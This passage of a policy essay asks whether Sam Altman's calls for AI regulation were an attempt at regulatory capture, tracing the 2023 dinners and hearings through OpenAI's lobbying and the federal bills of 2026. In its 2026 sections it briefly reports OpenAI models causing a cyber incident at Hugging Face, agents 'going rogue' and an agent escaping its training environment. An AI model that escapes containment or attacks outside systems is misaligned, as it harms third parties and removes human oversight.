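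Agenda-setting came up as important in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10, control of information in nine, status and the media in seven each, and donations and gifts in only four. Advocacy included private meetings and "salon dinners", and one interviewee had been to dinners that stretched the limits on gifts to "their broadest definition". One expert said some elected officials copy executives' views because they want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Whittaker had said much the same about Altman.

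The experts worried most about regulation being too weak or absent. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two doubted that it applied. One said developers weren't yet seeking such protection because they had not managed to commercialize their products, a reason that would weaken as sales grew. The other said regulatory barriers mattered little compared with "billion-dollar training runs", which is the position of the large developer in the invented example. Most interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI had already been captured.

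These counts measure what experts thought important, not how often a dinner or briefing changes policy. The sample was small and not random, and the table may have prompted some answers. Still, people with no AI company to protect worried much less about barriers to entry than Delangue, Mostaque and Andreessen did.

### Whether the dinner changed anything

West made the boldest claim about the dinner, saying in remarks posted by the AI Now Institute that the friendly Senate hearing reflected how effective such intimate events had been. But the dinner guests were House members, while it was senators who questioned Altman the next morning. Warner's dinner for senators took place after the hearing.

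Private meetings with senators are a better explanation than the dinner. Blumenthal said at the hearing that he had talked to Altman privately. Booker recalled sitting down with Altman and praised the values he had heard in "our conversations". So West may have been right about private access in general but wrong about this dinner.

The senators also had the idea of an agency or a license before they heard it from Altman. Welch had introduced a bill for a digital commission the year before, while he was still in the House. Graham had recently suggested licenses for social media platforms at another hearing, which Americans for Prosperity complained about.

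An effect on the House members who attended is more plausible, but showing it would require the guest list and a comparison of the guests with colleagues of the same party and similar interest in technology who did not attend. Without that comparison, any difference might only mean that members who already cared about AI were more likely to come. If the guests then became more likely than those colleagues to support licensing or ask OpenAI for advice, it would be reasonable to suspect that the dinner had influenced them. Emails or draft bills containing OpenAI's wording would be stronger evidence. Even then, the influence would count as capture only if the resulting policy served OpenAI at the public's expense.

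The published accounts name only a few guests, and none of them said the dinner had changed their mind about a rule. The closest was Khanna, who praised Altman for reducing the hype. If other guests also went home less worried, they could have treated AI as less urgent without it ever showing in their votes.

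## What Altman and Congress did next, 2023 to 2026

Congress never created the license or the agency that Altman asked for in May 2023. Two years later he returned to the Senate and opposed pre-release approval, which his 2023 plan would have required for the most capable models.

### Lobbying in Brussels and Sacramento

Five weeks after the Senate hearing, TIME published *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), which drew on documents showing that OpenAI had worked to weaken the European Union's AI Act while publicly calling for stronger guardrails. In 2022, the year before Altman asked Washington for stricter rules, OpenAI repeatedly told European officials that the act should not treat its general-purpose systems, including ChatGPT's precursor GPT-3, as "high risk", according to the summary in Slashdot's *OpenAI Lobbied the EU To Water Down AI Regulation*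 (2023). That label would have brought strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU’s AI Act* reports TIME's finding that OpenAI got changes to "significant elements" of the act.

The lobbying is good evidence for the charge that OpenAI wanted weak rules, because it concerned a real law and the company got some of what it wanted. Whether it was regulatory capture depends on whether the changes harmed the public. OpenAI could reasonably answer, as IBM did in the Senate, that the rules should depend on how people use a system. The lobbying is weak evidence for the charge that OpenAI wanted to shut out competitors, because smaller developers of general-purpose systems would have avoided the label too.

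In 2024 California legislators considered Senate Bill 1047, which was aimed mainly at the largest AI developers, including OpenAI. It would have required extra safety checks on models that cost more than $100 million to train. NDTV reported that companies would have had to be able to shut their systems down, take "reasonable care" to prevent a catastrophe, and send the state's attorney general a statement of compliance. The bill would have let the state sue companies that broke the rules, but it would not have required developers to get a license.

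OpenAI (2024) opposed California's AI safety bill in a letter to its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, on 21 August. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that only a "clear federal framework" would preserve the American lead over China. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticize "a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) reported that two former OpenAI researchers also attacked the company's position in a letter. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

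SB 1047 put the burden on the few leading developers, where Altman had told Senator Welch it belonged, and it required less of them than his proposed license would have. Critics who had predicted that OpenAI would praise regulation in general but oppose specific rules were more accurate than those who had predicted that it would welcome expensive rules it could afford. OpenAI could say that it had always wanted federal rules, and Altman had asked for a federal agency, but Congress was not close to passing anything that could replace the California bill.

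### Altman's return to the Senate in May 2025

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". The other witnesses were Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave, and Microsoft's Brad Smith. The committee's chairman, Texas Republican Ted Cruz, described a choice between entrepreneurial freedom and "the command and control policies of Europe".

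Altman's most quoted word that day was "disastrous". It was his answer when Cruz asked, in substance, what would happen to the American lead if the country followed Europe and made companies get government approval first. News summaries differed on what he was rejecting. Tech Policy Press wrote that he rejected proposals that developers "vet their systems before rolling them out", which sounds as if he opposed safety testing. The policy analyst Peter Wildeford wrote that he rejected government approval before release. Wildeford's version fits the exchange better, and OpenAI was already testing its own models. Cruz later told Fox Business that all four witnesses had agreed it would be disastrous to adopt "that heavy-handed regulatory approach".

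The question made it easy to say no. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* that senators and witnesses kept misdescribing SB 1047, which Cruz grouped with European law although it required no approval. Brian Shatz, a Hawaii Democrat, objected that nobody was proposing European-style laws and asked Altman whether he would be happy with no rules at all. "No, I think some policy is good," Altman said. He added that the more he learned about how the world works, the more he feared that regulation "could go too far". Although he still supported some policy, he had now rejected the central part of his 2023 plan, a regulator that could refuse permission.

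Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, asked about a much milder measure, technical standards that companies generally adopt by choice. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, develops such standards. According to the transcript in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), she asked for a yes or no on whether the country needs NIST to support the development of AI standards. "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful," Altman said. Su, Intrator and Smith all said yes. So Altman was less willing to accept government help with standards than Microsoft, his company's main backer. IAPP reported that Cruz called standards a "code word for regulation" and that Altman suggested the industry could work out the right ones itself.

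This testimony does not fit well with the idea that OpenAI wanted licensing to keep out competitors. A company with that plan would probably have defended licensing, particularly once it had more sales to protect. The testimony fits much better with the charge that OpenAI wanted weak rules, since the regulation Altman still supported was "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

The hearing also complicates the complaint about lawmakers' admiration for Altman. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (Goldman, 2025) described the senators as "largely friendly and deferential", as they had been in 2023. But the senators in 2023 were pleased that he wanted rules, while the majority in 2025 was pleased that he wanted few. Cruz did not need Altman to persuade him against regulation. On this evidence, Altman was following the senators at least as much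 as leading them.

Marcus had sat beside Altman in 2023 and vouched for his sincerity. A week later, in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, Marcus (2025) wrote of Altman's original testimony, "I believed him at the time, but I probably shouldn't have." He noted that the United States still had no national AI agency and that Congress was now trying to stop the states from regulating. Altman had also told Senator Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI. According to Marcus, Altman held an indirect stake through Y Combinator and owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and disclosed neither to the senators.

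### The visits of June and July 2026

Mike Johnson, who had hosted the 2023 dinner with Ted Lieu, met Altman again in January 2024, three months after becoming Speaker. According to Fox News, he told reporters that AI had unlimited potential but that "Sam agrees" there were dangers, and that Congress had a role to play. Altman said they had talked about balancing the "tremendous upside" against the risk.

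Altman and lawmakers met again on 3 June 2026. The day before, President Trump had signed an executive order asking AI companies to let the government test their models for up to 30 days before release. The testing was voluntary, and Altman wanted Congress to keep it that way. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* reported that he asked for more money for testing at the Commerce Department and more scientists who understood cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. He urged lawmakers to reject any requirement for federal approval before release. Without such a requirement, the government could not stop a company from releasing a model even if testing found a danger.

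Semafor described OpenAI's position differently, reporting that its latest recommendations included "mandatory review of models". The two accounts may be compatible, because a law could require a company to submit a model for review and still let the company decide whether to release it. Such a law would be stricter than Trump's order and much weaker than the license proposed in 2023.

OpenAI was also asking Congress to build on existing state laws, including a fairly strong one in Illinois. Semafor called this a notable departure from earlier Republican efforts to override them. The request was also friendlier to state regulation than OpenAI's response to SB 1047 had been, and it counts somewhat against the charge that the company only wants weak rules.

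Johnson called the June meeting "very good, productive" and said they had discussed a "light touch" framework. In 2023 he had advertised the dinner with a warning about an "unprecedented threat" to humanity. He then became one of the most powerful people in Congress and grew calmer about AI over three years of meetings. Lieu, his co-host, told reporters in June 2026 that Trump's order was not enough, that federal legislation was needed, and that states would have to provide "reasonable guardrails" until Congress acted. The two hosts had ended up roughly where their parties were, so party explains the difference between them better than the dinner does, even if Johnson's shift could look like a result of Altman's access.

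Altman returned to Washington on 29 July in a weaker position. In mid-July Hugging Face, whose chief executive had been one of the first critics of licensing, had reported a security incident. On 21 July OpenAI said that its own models had caused the incident during a test of their hacking abilities, and called it "an unprecedented cyber incident".

Reports differ on what Altman then asked for. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) says that he supported legislation "to slow AI development", and that OpenAI had "changed tack" after two of its agents went rogue. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit*, which draws on Bloomberg, Politico and CNBC, describes a narrower position. It says he was "certainly" supportive of legislation on AI and cybersecurity but had not discussed specific bills. He thought the government should be able to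 test models with new levels of capability but did not commit to mandatory vetting.

The narrower account is probably safer to rely on, since it quotes some of Altman's words, while Semafor's short item quotes nothing from him about slowing development. He could still have said both, because Congress could slow AI without vetting each model. Neither report contains a renewed call for the license.

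### The proposal of November 2026

In September OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped its closed training environment. That month Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for the most advanced AI. On 30 November he and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability.

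Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes how the limits would work. The companies would agree on a series of capability thresholds, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

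Much of this resembles the 2023 licensing proposal, but without the government agency. The new proposal left out where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Without those details, it would be open to Marcus's old objection that a rule can look strict and change nothing.

The proposal also revived the worry about a cartel of leading developers. It would not directly burden a start-up far below the first threshold, but the leading companies would be under less pressure to outdo one another. OpenAI said openly that it wanted shared rules so that cautious developers would not fall behind. *People must remain in control of the future*, the OpenAI post that contains the proposal, praises competition for giving people choice and preventing a concentration of power. Whether limits would preserve that competition depends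 on who sets them, and the post leaves this to "society".

### Federal law in December 2026

The United States still has no federal AI license, no AI agency of the kind Altman described, and no law requiring pre-release approval. The most developed alternative came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. On 4 June 2026, the day after Altman's visit, they released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026).

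Their draft would require independent safety audits, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers, Semafor reported. Companies would also have to disclose when AI was a "substantial factor" in mass layoffs. In return, the draft would override state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. One safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

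On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill drawn from the draft, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main requirements as audits, incident reports, risk-management plans and published descriptions of models, with duties that vary by the size of the developer. Altman had asked for independent audits in 2023, but the list includes no licensing requirement. The lighter duties for smaller developers also address part of the complaint about barriers to entry.

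Democratic representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the committee to take up the bill in September and, after the Hugging Face incident, to add language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

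A narrower bill by Obernolte comes closest to what Altman requested in June. It would write the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law and authorize funding for it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee advanced the bill on 25 June, three weeks after Altman's visit. The timing alone does not show that Altman influenced it, and people worried about capture have also asked for more government expertise.

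ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states have kept passing AI laws despite Trump's warning not to. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and take over in January. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) suggests this could bring a federal standard but not end the patchwork of state laws. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that a strict bill would still have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation.

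### Why Altman changed his position

Marcus thinks Altman never meant his call for regulation. In his view, Altman is "phenomenal at reading the room" and tells people what they want to hear. The best evidence for this is the lobbying in Europe, which came before the testimony and so cannot reflect a later change of mind. It is not conclusive, because OpenAI was resisting duties on existing systems, while Altman wanted licenses for future ones. Altman had also called for regulation in 2015, when he was not addressing senators.

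Wildeford pointed to the change of president. The senators went from discussing how to rein in AI under Biden to discussing how to build more of it under Trump. This explanation fits the 2025 hearing well, but OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, while Biden was still president and before the presidential election.

OpenAI's commercial growth explains the opposition of 2024 and 2025 better than it explains a proposal in November 2026 to limit the company's own most advanced products. A company with more to sell loses more from each month it waits for approval. According to Goldman, half of the OpenAI staff who had studied the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by the summer of 2024, and by May 2025 nearly a fifth of the company's staff worked in sales. In June 2026 the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and ARY News' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to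 require AI model approvals* noted that federal requirements could cut profits by delaying new models.

The incidents of 2026 are the most likely reason for that last change. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". That is the company's own estimate, but stopping work is more persuasive than another statement in favor of safety. However, the proposal came four weeks after an election that gave Congress to the party more inclined to regulate, so Marcus's theory would have predicted it too.

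Proposing a rule also carries little risk if Congress is unlikely to pass it. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* observed in April 2026 that AI companies can propose sweeping ideas that will probably not be adopted "and still claim they warned Washington". A better test of Altman's intentions would be whether he supports a bill that could pass and would give the government power to stop an OpenAI release.
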